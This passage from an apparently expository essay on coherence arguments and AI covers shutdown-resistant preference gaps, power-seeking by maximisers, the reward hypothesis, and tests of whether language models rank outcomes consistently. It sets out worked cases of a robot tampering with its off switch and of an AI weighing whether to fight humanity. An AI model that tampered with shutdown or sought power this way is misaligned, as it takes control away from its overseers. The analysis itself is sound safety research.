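This pressure may be too weak to matter much. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions that must hold for the pressure to change an agent. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences at once, and the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent also has to see the loss as a reason to change and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent with circular preferences might decide that losing the money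 was fine, because it approved of every trade. Developers could change the agent, but they would mainly want it to share their preferences, and might make it more consistent only as a side effect.

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the whole argument in "Will AI avoid exploitation?", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. According to a summary by Harris, Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how maximisers will behave.

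Bales argues against the second claim partly on the grounds that there is no true money pump for continuity. He imagines a system that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Like the councillor who feared the dam, it would pay a fixed sum to remove even a tiny risk of that suffering, but it would get something it values in return. A swindler who threatened to cause infinite suffering unless it paid him £100 might also fail, because the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could prevent more suffering elsewhere.

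The usual argument for the first claim is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will discard those that perform badly. But this removes only faults that affect performance. Many people who choose in Allais's pattern do their jobs well, and a machine could have circular preferences that it never needs to act on. Pettigrew's objection that a person is unlikely to meet a dean who exploits her is stronger here than it was against Gustafsson, because a prediction about machines depends on which losses they will actually suffer.

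Even a perfect maximiser could want almost anything, so knowing that a system is one does little to help predict its behaviour. Bales suggests that finding out what goals a system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than refining a formal model of how it chooses.

Levine gives two reasons to expect agents to resemble maximisers. Competition may select against agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning makes an objective explicit by scoring actions with a numerical reward. But he adds that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their goal, especially in settings unlike their training. Training therefore makes an agent more likely to pursue some goal consistently, but developers cannot assume they know which one.

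### Leaving gaps on purpose

If a gap in an agent's ranking does not make it exploitable, designers might create one deliberately. Some theorists, including Thornley, hope that such a gap could make an agent willing to let people shut it down. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot has an off switch and can use some of its playing time to tamper with the switch.

| | Shutdown on Monday | Shutdown on Friday |
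|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% chance, 3 wins | 50% chance, 15 wins |
| Tamper with the switch | 10% chance, 2 wins | 90% chance, 14 wins |

A robot that maximises expected wins will tamper, because that brings 12.8 wins on average instead of 9. Now suppose the robot prefers more wins when the shutdown day is the same, but has no preference between a Monday shutdown and a Friday shutdown, however many wins each brings. Suppose it also prefers any option that brings more wins whichever day the shutdown comes. It will then leave the switch alone, since tampering means one fewer win on either day. For the same reason, it would not give up a win to bring the shutdown forward. Indifference would not have the same effect, because a robot that was indifferent between 3 wins by Monday and 15 by Friday would prefer 16 by Friday to 3 by Monday, and might give something up to get them.

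One objection is that training could close the gap. If developers rewarded the robot for every win, they would probably teach it to prefer 15 wins to 3, whichever day it shut down. To avoid this, they would need to reward good play without also rewarding a longer week. A gap might also close without anyone intending it, as with Grace's creature, whose range of acceptable prices can narrow to a single price as it becomes more consistent.

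The robot might also fill the gap itself, since Omohundro expected machines to rewrite themselves to become more rational. But he expected them to protect their existing goals too. The robot now prefers leaving the switch alone to tampering with it, so it has a reason not to become one that would tamper. This gives some protection if the robot controls the changes, but none if its developers fill the gap by accident.

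### Seeking power with unknown goals

Step 4 also needs an argument that maximisers with many different goals would behave in similar ways. Tarsney (2025) tries to provide one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although he is sceptical of coherence arguments for that assumption. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he imagines drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He excludes only agents that are indifferent to everything. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

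A randomly chosen agent is more likely than not to choose a position that lets it do everything another position does, and something more. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even take a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because an agent that survives could still do nothing, with roughly the same results as if it had not survived.

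But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. In a simple version of Tarsney's example, an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two powers. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 50% and leave the others at one in six each. The table gives the highest expected utility that each of two agents could get from each power.

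| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the power to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses the power to make the good outcome more likely. We cannot tell which power a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing how common each type is. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which position agents with unknown goals will tend to prefer.

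The prediction is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be useful for almost any goal. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argued that a machine that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, would have less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. If victory is worth 1 to it, defeat 0 and cooperation 0.3, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 30%.

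Developers will not choose a machine's goals at random, so these results do not give the probability that a real system will seek power. Tarsney allows that actual AI agents may predictably have values that disincline them to seek power. An agent might also be averse to seizing power as such, much as the dinner guest avoids taking the last apple even though she would enjoy it.

### The demand for agents

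People may also build goal-directed machines because such machines are useful. Tarsney writes that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but developers can put it inside a larger system. A user gives the system an objective, the model makes a plan, and the system carries it out, adjusting to what happens. Such a system can do work that a company would otherwise pay people to do. Levine adds that competition pushes firms to delegate work even to systems they do not understand. A trading program may make more money than a human trader even though its creators cannot explain how, and firms that refuse to use such programs may lose business to firms that use them.

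This is a strong reason to expect goal-directed AI, and it does not depend on money pumps. But it does not establish step 4, because customers do not usually want an agent that pursues its task no matter what. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants it to look for another route if the plane is full, but also to stop if she cancels the trip.

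## Whether one reward can express every goal

A developer who wants an agent to book flights, and also to stop when the customer cancels, has to train it to do both. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to raise the total reward it can expect. Later rewards often count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, successive rewards of 1, 0 and 5 add up to 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05.

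Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number, called reward, received over time. This reward hypothesis posits a single end in the formal sense, with the further condition that the total can be divided into amounts received at successive times.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

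In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the larger claim that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. In one of their examples, a program receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, pointed out how closely this resembles a familiar warning in AI safety, about a machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They also objected to the single number. Silver and his co-authors had answered in advance that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighting makes some good compromises impossible to choose. For example, a taxi might have three routes:

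| | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 1 |
| Back streets | 1 | 10 |
| Ring road | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, the motorway and the back streets each score 5.5 and the ring road scores 5. Any other weights raise the score of either the motorway or the back streets and leave the ring road at 5, so the ring road never scores highest. But a passenger who dislikes both danger and delay might well prefer the ring road.

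The example counts against adding up objectives with fixed weights, but not against using a single number. If the passenger judges each route by its lower score, her utilities for the three routes are 1, 1 and 5, and the ring road ranks highest.

Vamplew and colleagues also argued, more practically, that a program that has learned the speed and safety of each route separately can switch routes as soon as its owner decides that safety matters more, while one that has only received a combined number has to learn again. This is a reason to keep the objectives separate during learning, but a single reward might still express the owner's goal at any one time. In another reply, Glukhov (2022) traced the idea of a single reward to behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a self-interested person. That origin may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't establish whether the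 idea is true.

### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which conditions a goal must meet for one reward to express it. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over them. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history.

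Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. Suppose the taxi gains 3 points for speed and 1 for safety on the first half of a trip, then 2 for speed and 4 for safety on the second. The lower total rises from 1 to 5, so the second half earns a reward of 4. If the taxi had instead gained 1 for speed and 3 for safety on the first half, the lower total would have risen from 1 to 3, and the same second half would have earned only 2.

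Most methods of reinforcement learning use a simpler kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. If A and B are two possible continuations and t is a step that comes before either, then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

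u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h.

A robot that looks after a plant can break the fifth condition. Suppose one watering is worth 1, none is worth 0, and two are worth −1 because they drown the plant. The first watering adds 1 and the second subtracts 2, so γ would have to be −2. The developer can solve this by adding a sensor for damp soil. Watering dry soil then earns 1 and watering damp soil earns −2, so the robot no longer needs to remember whether it has watered the plant.

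David Abel and colleagues raised another difficulty in a 2021 paper. A designer may care what a program would do in a situation that never arises. She might want a security robot that would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers it one. Bowling and colleagues assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories, so no reward can favour this robot over a corruptible one that otherwise behaves the same. Someone who values good character apart from good conduct would reject that assumption.

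The fifth condition is mostly about memory, and a developer can often meet it by giving the program more information. The other four exclude some goals however much information the program has. The graduate who could not rank accounting against the orchestra has incomplete preferences, so no single reward expresses them. Bowling and colleagues respond to the evidence that people choose inconsistently by saying that having a goal is different from acting on it well. This reply works when people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes, but some people who choose in Allais's pattern stand by their choices.

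### A limit on expected harm

A factory manager wants the highest expected output with expected harm of at most 1. She prefers any plan within the limit to any plan that exceeds it.

| Plan | Expected output | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 5 | 1 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 0.5 | 0 |

She prefers Y to X, because X breaks the limit. But she prefers an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z, because both are within the limit and the first produces more. Her preference reverses when she mixes each plan with the same chance of Z, which violates independence. No utilities fit both choices, since the first requires u(Y) > u(X), and the second requires

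½u(X) + ½u(Z) > ½u(Y) + ½u(Z),

and therefore u(X) > u(Y). No single reward can express her goal.

Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that such goals can also violate continuity. The manager prefers the even chance of X or Z to Y, and Y to X. If she gets the even chance with probability p and X otherwise, the expected harm is 2 − p, which is over the limit unless p is exactly 1. So no value of p makes her indifferent between this gamble and Y.

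She might try to get the same result by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward. The best plan within her limit is an even chance of X or Y, with an average output of 5.5 and average harm of 1. If the penalty is 4 per unit of harm, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1, so the program always chooses X. If the penalty is 5, X is worth 0 and Y is still worth 1, so it always chooses Y. At exactly 4.5, X, Y and every mixture of them are worth the same, so the reward doesn't favor the even chance over any other mixture.

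A defender of the reward hypothesis could question the goal itself. If the manager tosses a coin and it selects X, she is about to cause an expected harm of 2, which her own rule forbids. If she applies the rule again, she will drop X and the plan will fail. To carry out the plan, she has to act against her later preference, like the woman who would have to turn down a guaranteed million.

The limit seems more natural if the factory runs for a thousand days and she wants the average harm to stay below 1. But if she cares about the total harm that actually occurs, she can give a very low utility to every history in which the total exceeds 1,000. Those preferences satisfy independence, and a reward that depends on the running total can express them. The counterexample is valid, but it applies only to people who want to limit the average across possible outcomes, and it is unclear how many do.

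### Constraints, strict priority and several rewards

Developers who do want such a limit can give the program separate numbers for output and harm and state the limit directly. This expresses the manager's goal exactly, but the best policy may have to choose at random, as between X and Y, and may depend on where the program starts. With a single discounted reward and a finite number of situations and actions, there is always a policy that is best from every starting point and never chooses at random.

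*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) develops an alternative that keeps this advantage. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that lists of numbers, compared lexicographically like the councillor's water and electricity, can represent preferences that are complete, transitive and independent but not continuous. The paper extends his result to sequences of events by adding a condition called memorylessness, which requires that an event either leave the ranking of everything that might follow unchanged or, like the end of a game, make whatever follows irrelevant.

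They then added a condition called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. Two numbers are then enough. The program first compares the probabilities of avoiding the disaster. It compares the expected rewards if no disaster happens only when those probabilities are equal. It would prefer a 99.9% chance of safety with a reward of 1 to a 99.8% chance with a reward of 1,000.

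Here is what each method would choose in the factory, if the program may also choose at random between plans:

| Method | Choice | Output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output minus 4 × harm | X | 10 | 2 |
| Output minus 5 × harm | Y | 1 | 0 |
| Harm of at most 1 | Even chance of X or Y | 5.5 | 1 |
| Least harm, then most output | Y | 1 | 0 |

Strict priority has the same drawback here as it had for the ranger. Real options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a program that estimated risks precisely would almost always ignore output. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, that such objectives may be uncommon, and that problems with strict priorities are still hard for programs to solve.

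A developer can also keep several rewards without setting a limit or a priority. Training then produces a set of policies, none of which is better than another on every reward, and someone still has to choose among them. That person can see how much output she would give up for each reduction in harm.

Developers often infer these rewards from people's judgements. They show someone two examples of a program's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a single reward to the answers. If the person cannot decide, developers commonly discard the comparison. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer that the two are equally good or incomparable. An answer of "incomparable" is informative because it suggests that one example is better in some respect and worse in another.

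If someone says she cannot compare two drives, her answer does not reveal which is better in which respect. The first may be faster and less safe, or slower and safer. Both explanations fit her answer, but the explanations in between, in which the drives are nearly alike, fit it badly. A method that improves its estimate in small steps can therefore get stuck on a poor one. Drago and colleagues proved that every model that handles the extreme cases sensibly has this problem. They also assume that the developer already knows how many objectives there are.

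### Drives as limits

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes that the field relax the reward hypothesis, among other assumptions. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take up that criticism with an argument from biology. They accept that an animal with many drives might still maximise one quantity, even if hunger matters more at some times than at others, because the reward can depend on the animal's condition. Their objection is that an animal has to keep some quantities, such as body temperature and acidity, within lethal limits and gains nothing by maximising them. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit has the same kind of goal as the factory manager, and its best policy may be to forage only half the time.

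But lethal limits in the body do not imply a limit on expected risk. An animal that maximised its expected number of offspring would also avoid overheating, since dying would prevent it from having more, and its preferences would satisfy independence. If food became more plentiful, this animal should accept more danger to get it, whereas an animal with a fixed limit on expected risk should not. To support their argument, Hamidi and Deacon need evidence that animals keep to such a limit when food becomes more plentiful.

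They also argue that completeness fails because grass and grasshoppers succeed in different ways, so nobody can rank them. This seems right about evolution, which has no overall ranking of species, but it does not show that any individual grasshopper has incomplete preferences.

### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards with the words and grammar of a language. Rewards get their meaning from how they rank policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two sets of rewards that produce the same ranking express the same goal, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

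A developer can therefore change the rewards without changing the goal, but only in certain ways. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets herself the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If she gets 1 point for each minute of improvement and loses nothing for getting slower, she can earn 10 points every two days by alternating between a slow run and one ten minutes faster, without ever getting fitter. If she also loses a point for each minute she slows down, she gains nothing by alternating. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the goal.

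Abel and Ho list about a dozen ways of stating goals, including constraints and strict priorities, and compare what each can express and how easily a program can work with it. In their view, a developer may have good reason to use a single reward even when it cannot express everything she wants, because a single reward makes planning and learning easier.

### The reward and what the trained system pursues

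Bowling and colleagues separately consider the case in which a designer has the preferences and a program does the learning. The designer may observe things that the program cannot, and she conveys her ranking through the rewards. If her ranking meets the conditions, a suitable reward exists, but a program trained on it will not necessarily adopt her goal.

Vamplew and colleagues draw a similar distinction in biology. Natural selection favours whatever leads to reproduction, but the animals it produces seek food, water, company and sex, and need not have any idea of reproduction as a goal. Training on one reward could likewise produce a program with several final ends. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such a program might develop its own internal rewards, much as animals have a taste for particular nutrients, but they think it is more practical for developers to design several rewards from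 the start.

As with the girl who came to love sailing, the reward may explain how a tendency arose without being what the program now seeks. Suppose two programs learn to collect pebbles on beaches where pebbles are always plentiful. One ends up seeking pebbles and the other beaches, but they earn the same reward throughout training. On a beach with no pebbles left, the first would leave and the second would stay. A developer who knew only the reward and how much of it each program had earned could not have predicted which one would leave.

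## Tests of whether language models choose from one ranking

A developer could tell the two pebble collectors apart by putting them on an empty beach. Researchers have mostly used an easier method to test language models. They describe pairs of outcomes, make the model pick one from each pair, and check whether a single ranking could explain its choices.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the positions of the outcomes in case the model tended to pick one letter.

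Models do not always repeat their answers, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 0, a kayak 1 and a flat in New York 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak over the parrot 84% of the time, the flat over the kayak 84% of the time, and the flat over the parrot 98% of the time. The researchers fitted the utilities to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the rest.

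The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge. The study covered open models of many sizes, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Larger models also assigned gambles values closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they become more capable.

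The method gives similar results with newer models. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare 144 descriptions of how an AI tutor might behave. He reports that its preferences were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities matched about 93% of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

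Many of these comparisons are easy, though. A model that has learned from human writing will probably rank a fall in poverty above a kayak however someone words the question. Autenrieth wrote three versions for each teaching principle, one that follows it, one neutral and one that violates it, so many of his pairs set good teaching against bad. High accuracy on such pairs shows that the model separates good outcomes from bad ones, but it gives little evidence of how the model ranks outcomes that are close in value.

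In close calls, the order of the options often decides the answer. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities more accurate, which supports their interpretation. But the resulting ranking describes an average over both orders of the options, while a user presents them in only one.

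Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities as a common measure of the value of human lives. For each country they fitted a curve U = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of people, and calculated that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. This ratio is sensitive to a, which measures how strongly utility depends on N. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 1 and 10 to 1 when a is 0.5. When a model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of people, even a slight preference between countries will therefore make it appear to value lives very unequally.

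### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They reason that if a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list, they wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A ladder might run, for instance, from a very deep recession to a mild one.

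Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked them and marked 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the steps were in the right order, and the researchers kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed every check. Each model compared each ladder's seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with the options swapped half the time. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves.

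A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves. In the researchers' example, a model chooses the seven versions over the same statement at these rates:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because of one small dip at the fifth version. Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The researchers ran six of the models both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through the question before it answers:

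| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4, and Nano most of all. It made less difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with it.

The scores do not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini, the middle size in its family, beat the full model both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with it. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. Three sizes of one family are weak evidence about size in general, and *Utility Engineering* covered a much wider range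 of ability, but its claim that coherence grows with capability does not hold on this test.

Ajayi and colleagues call their test "deliberately unforgiving" and report other measures on which the models do better. Most of the observed curves were close to a curve that never falls, and 77% had a statistically significant trend. For 95% of ladders, a version's position helped to predict choices the researchers had held back. They acknowledge that a model may be unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart. This explains little of GPT-5.4's low score, because when the model compared two versions from the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99% of the time.

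A curve passes only if none of its six steps falls. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not falling, 61% of curves would pass. An average pass rate of 59.5% is therefore compatible with models getting more than 90% of steps right.

The test can also be too lenient. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the fixed statement produces a flat curve of zeros, which passes. Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves and the fewest individual curves with a significant trend. Some of its lead may therefore come from comparisons in which improving the outcome never changed its answer. Its answers in those comparisons are consistent, but the comparisons are a weak test of whether the model responds to improvements.

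Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed on 89% of curves about life and species but only 43% of those about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. The explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only four were about life and species.

### Which of two wrongs is worse

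*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' moral choices are transitive, since a ranking by wrongness is impossible without transitivity. The researchers described violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model might have to say whether it is worse for a boy to throw rocks at cows or for a former general to say publicly that he would never buy an American product. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each group in two orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of choices.

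Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They read the probability that each model assigned to "1" or "2" as its first piece of output, rather than counting repeated answers, and compared these probabilities with three statistical models of transitive choice.

The weak utility model requires one ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair. The high certainty model raises that minimum to 90%. Under the random utility model, the language model can switch between rankings, as long as each is transitive. If it chooses physical care over sanctity 90% of the time and sanctity over loyalty 90% of the time, it must then choose physical care over loyalty at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% for that last pair would satisfy the weak utility model but not the random utility model.

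| | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (12 sets) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (12 sets) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| All five models (60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If coin tosses decided all 21 pairs, only 0.24% of sets would be transitive, far below the observed 36 out of 60. But reversing the order of the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking, or where transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 cases. Swapping two neighbouring principles counted as a change, but some changes were much larger. In one group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven when the descriptions were in their original order, and as the second least serious when they were reversed.

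Choosing by position could produce a transitive ranking. If the description of a fairness wrong always appears before one about liberty, and both appear before one about loyalty, a model that always picks the first description will rank them in that order. When the researchers reverse every pair, the model will produce the opposite ranking, which is also transitive. Passing a transitivity test in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model is comparing the wrongs themselves.

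The researchers kept reasoning off throughout because they needed the probabilities before the model had written anything. They also had to leave out Claude because Anthropic does not release those probabilities. The ladder results give some reason to expect that reasoning would help, at least for OpenAI's models, but Wasson and colleagues leave the question open.

### A ranking that exists only in the average

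Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets. The averaged choices of four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the random utility model, and their rankings were nearly the same, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averaged choices passed the random utility test, although it had failed that test on every separate set. The averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

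A small example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Each row gives how often a model judges the first wrong to be worse than the second:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Sanctity over loyalty | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Care over loyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, care beats sanctity, sanctity beats loyalty and loyalty beats care. In the second set, all three results are reversed. Neither set can come from one ranking or from a mixture of rankings, but their average puts care first, sanctity second and loyalty third.

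Another possible explanation for the shared ranking is that the models were responding to how bad each act was, whatever principle it violated. In every group, human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than the violations of loyalty.

Averaging is sometimes justified. Mazeika and colleagues averaged two arrangements of the same pair, which removes a bias towards one answer letter. Wasson and colleagues averaged over different acts as well, and a model could reasonably rank cruelty above disloyalty in one group of cases and below it in another. But both kinds of averaging can hide that a model's answer depends on how the question is asked.

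### Points against pain and pleasure

Options can be ranked without a common measure, but trade-offs between different goods might reveal one. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told the models that the goal was to get as many points as possible, but that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain. They varied the pain's stated intensity, either from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, they told the models instead that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

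Without pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. With them, four models made at least one clear trade-off, in which most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure was strong enough. These were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild, but almost always chose points over pleasure however intense. The researchers suspect that this reflects safety training, which may override any weighing of points against pain or pleasure.

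Even the four models that made trade-offs were inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded points for less pain on both scales, but ignored pleasure. Command R+ was the only model to make a trade-off in all four versions of the game, but it went back to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating", apparently because it did not treat that word as the top of the scale.

A switching point is also weak evidence that a model uses a common measure. A model that gives up one point to avoid pain of level 6 may be comparing amounts of something, or it may be following a rule against accepting pain above level 5. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring how much pain a point offsets and how much pleasure replaces a point, then testing whether those figures predict the model's choices between pain and pleasure. Keeling and colleagues did not test choices between pain and pleasure. They also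 do not claim that the models feel either, and they point out that a model could represent how pain motivates people without being motivated by it.

Some software uses a language model to turn a person's description of what she wants into dollar values. If the model estimates that a balcony is worth $100 a month to her and a quiet street $60, it should also estimate that she would pay $40 a month more for a flat with the balcony than for a similar one on the quiet street. A more recent paper, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), tests whether a single stable utility in dollars can reproduce such judgments and concludes that it cannot. These are estimates of somebody else's preferences, however, so their inconsistency does not show that a model's own choices lack a common measure.

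### Why the results differ

The high and low scores can mostly be true together, because the tests require different things:

| Study | What a model must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Avoid circles among varied outcomes, after averaging over both orders | Circles in under 1% of triples for the largest models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Never become less likely to choose an outcome as it improves | 59.5% of curves |
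| Wasson and colleagues | Follow one ranking on all 21 pairs, in one order of presentation | 60% of sets |

The first result counts individual triples, while the other two count whole curves or whole sets, which can fail because of a single fault. A set of seven moral wrongs contains 35 triples. If each triple independently had a 1% chance of forming a circle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. This figure is only rough, because triples that share a pair are not independent, but it shows how many sets can fail even when few triples form circles.

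A model can fail the ladder test without having circular preferences. If it chooses one version of an outcome over a fixed statement 90% of the time, but a better version only 80% of the time, it fails the test. It still prefers both versions to the statement, though, and one ranking fits these preferences. Its preferences form a circle only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it, so that the model prefers the original version to the statement, the statement to the better version, and the better version to the original.

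The results also depend on how difficult the comparisons are. A kayak and an asteroid differ greatly in value, whereas the acts in each of Wasson's groups had roughly similar severity ratings. Models seem to have a fairly stable broad ordering of good and bad outcomes, but their choices between options of similar value seem to depend heavily on wording, position and whether they reason first. For the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, there is good evidence that the broad ordering becomes more consistent as models become more capable. The evidence for a similar improvement in close choices is much weaker.

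GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the most recent models tested, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The ladder study used GPT-5.5 only as a judge. None of the studies shows whether the current leading models would do better.

### From answers to long tasks

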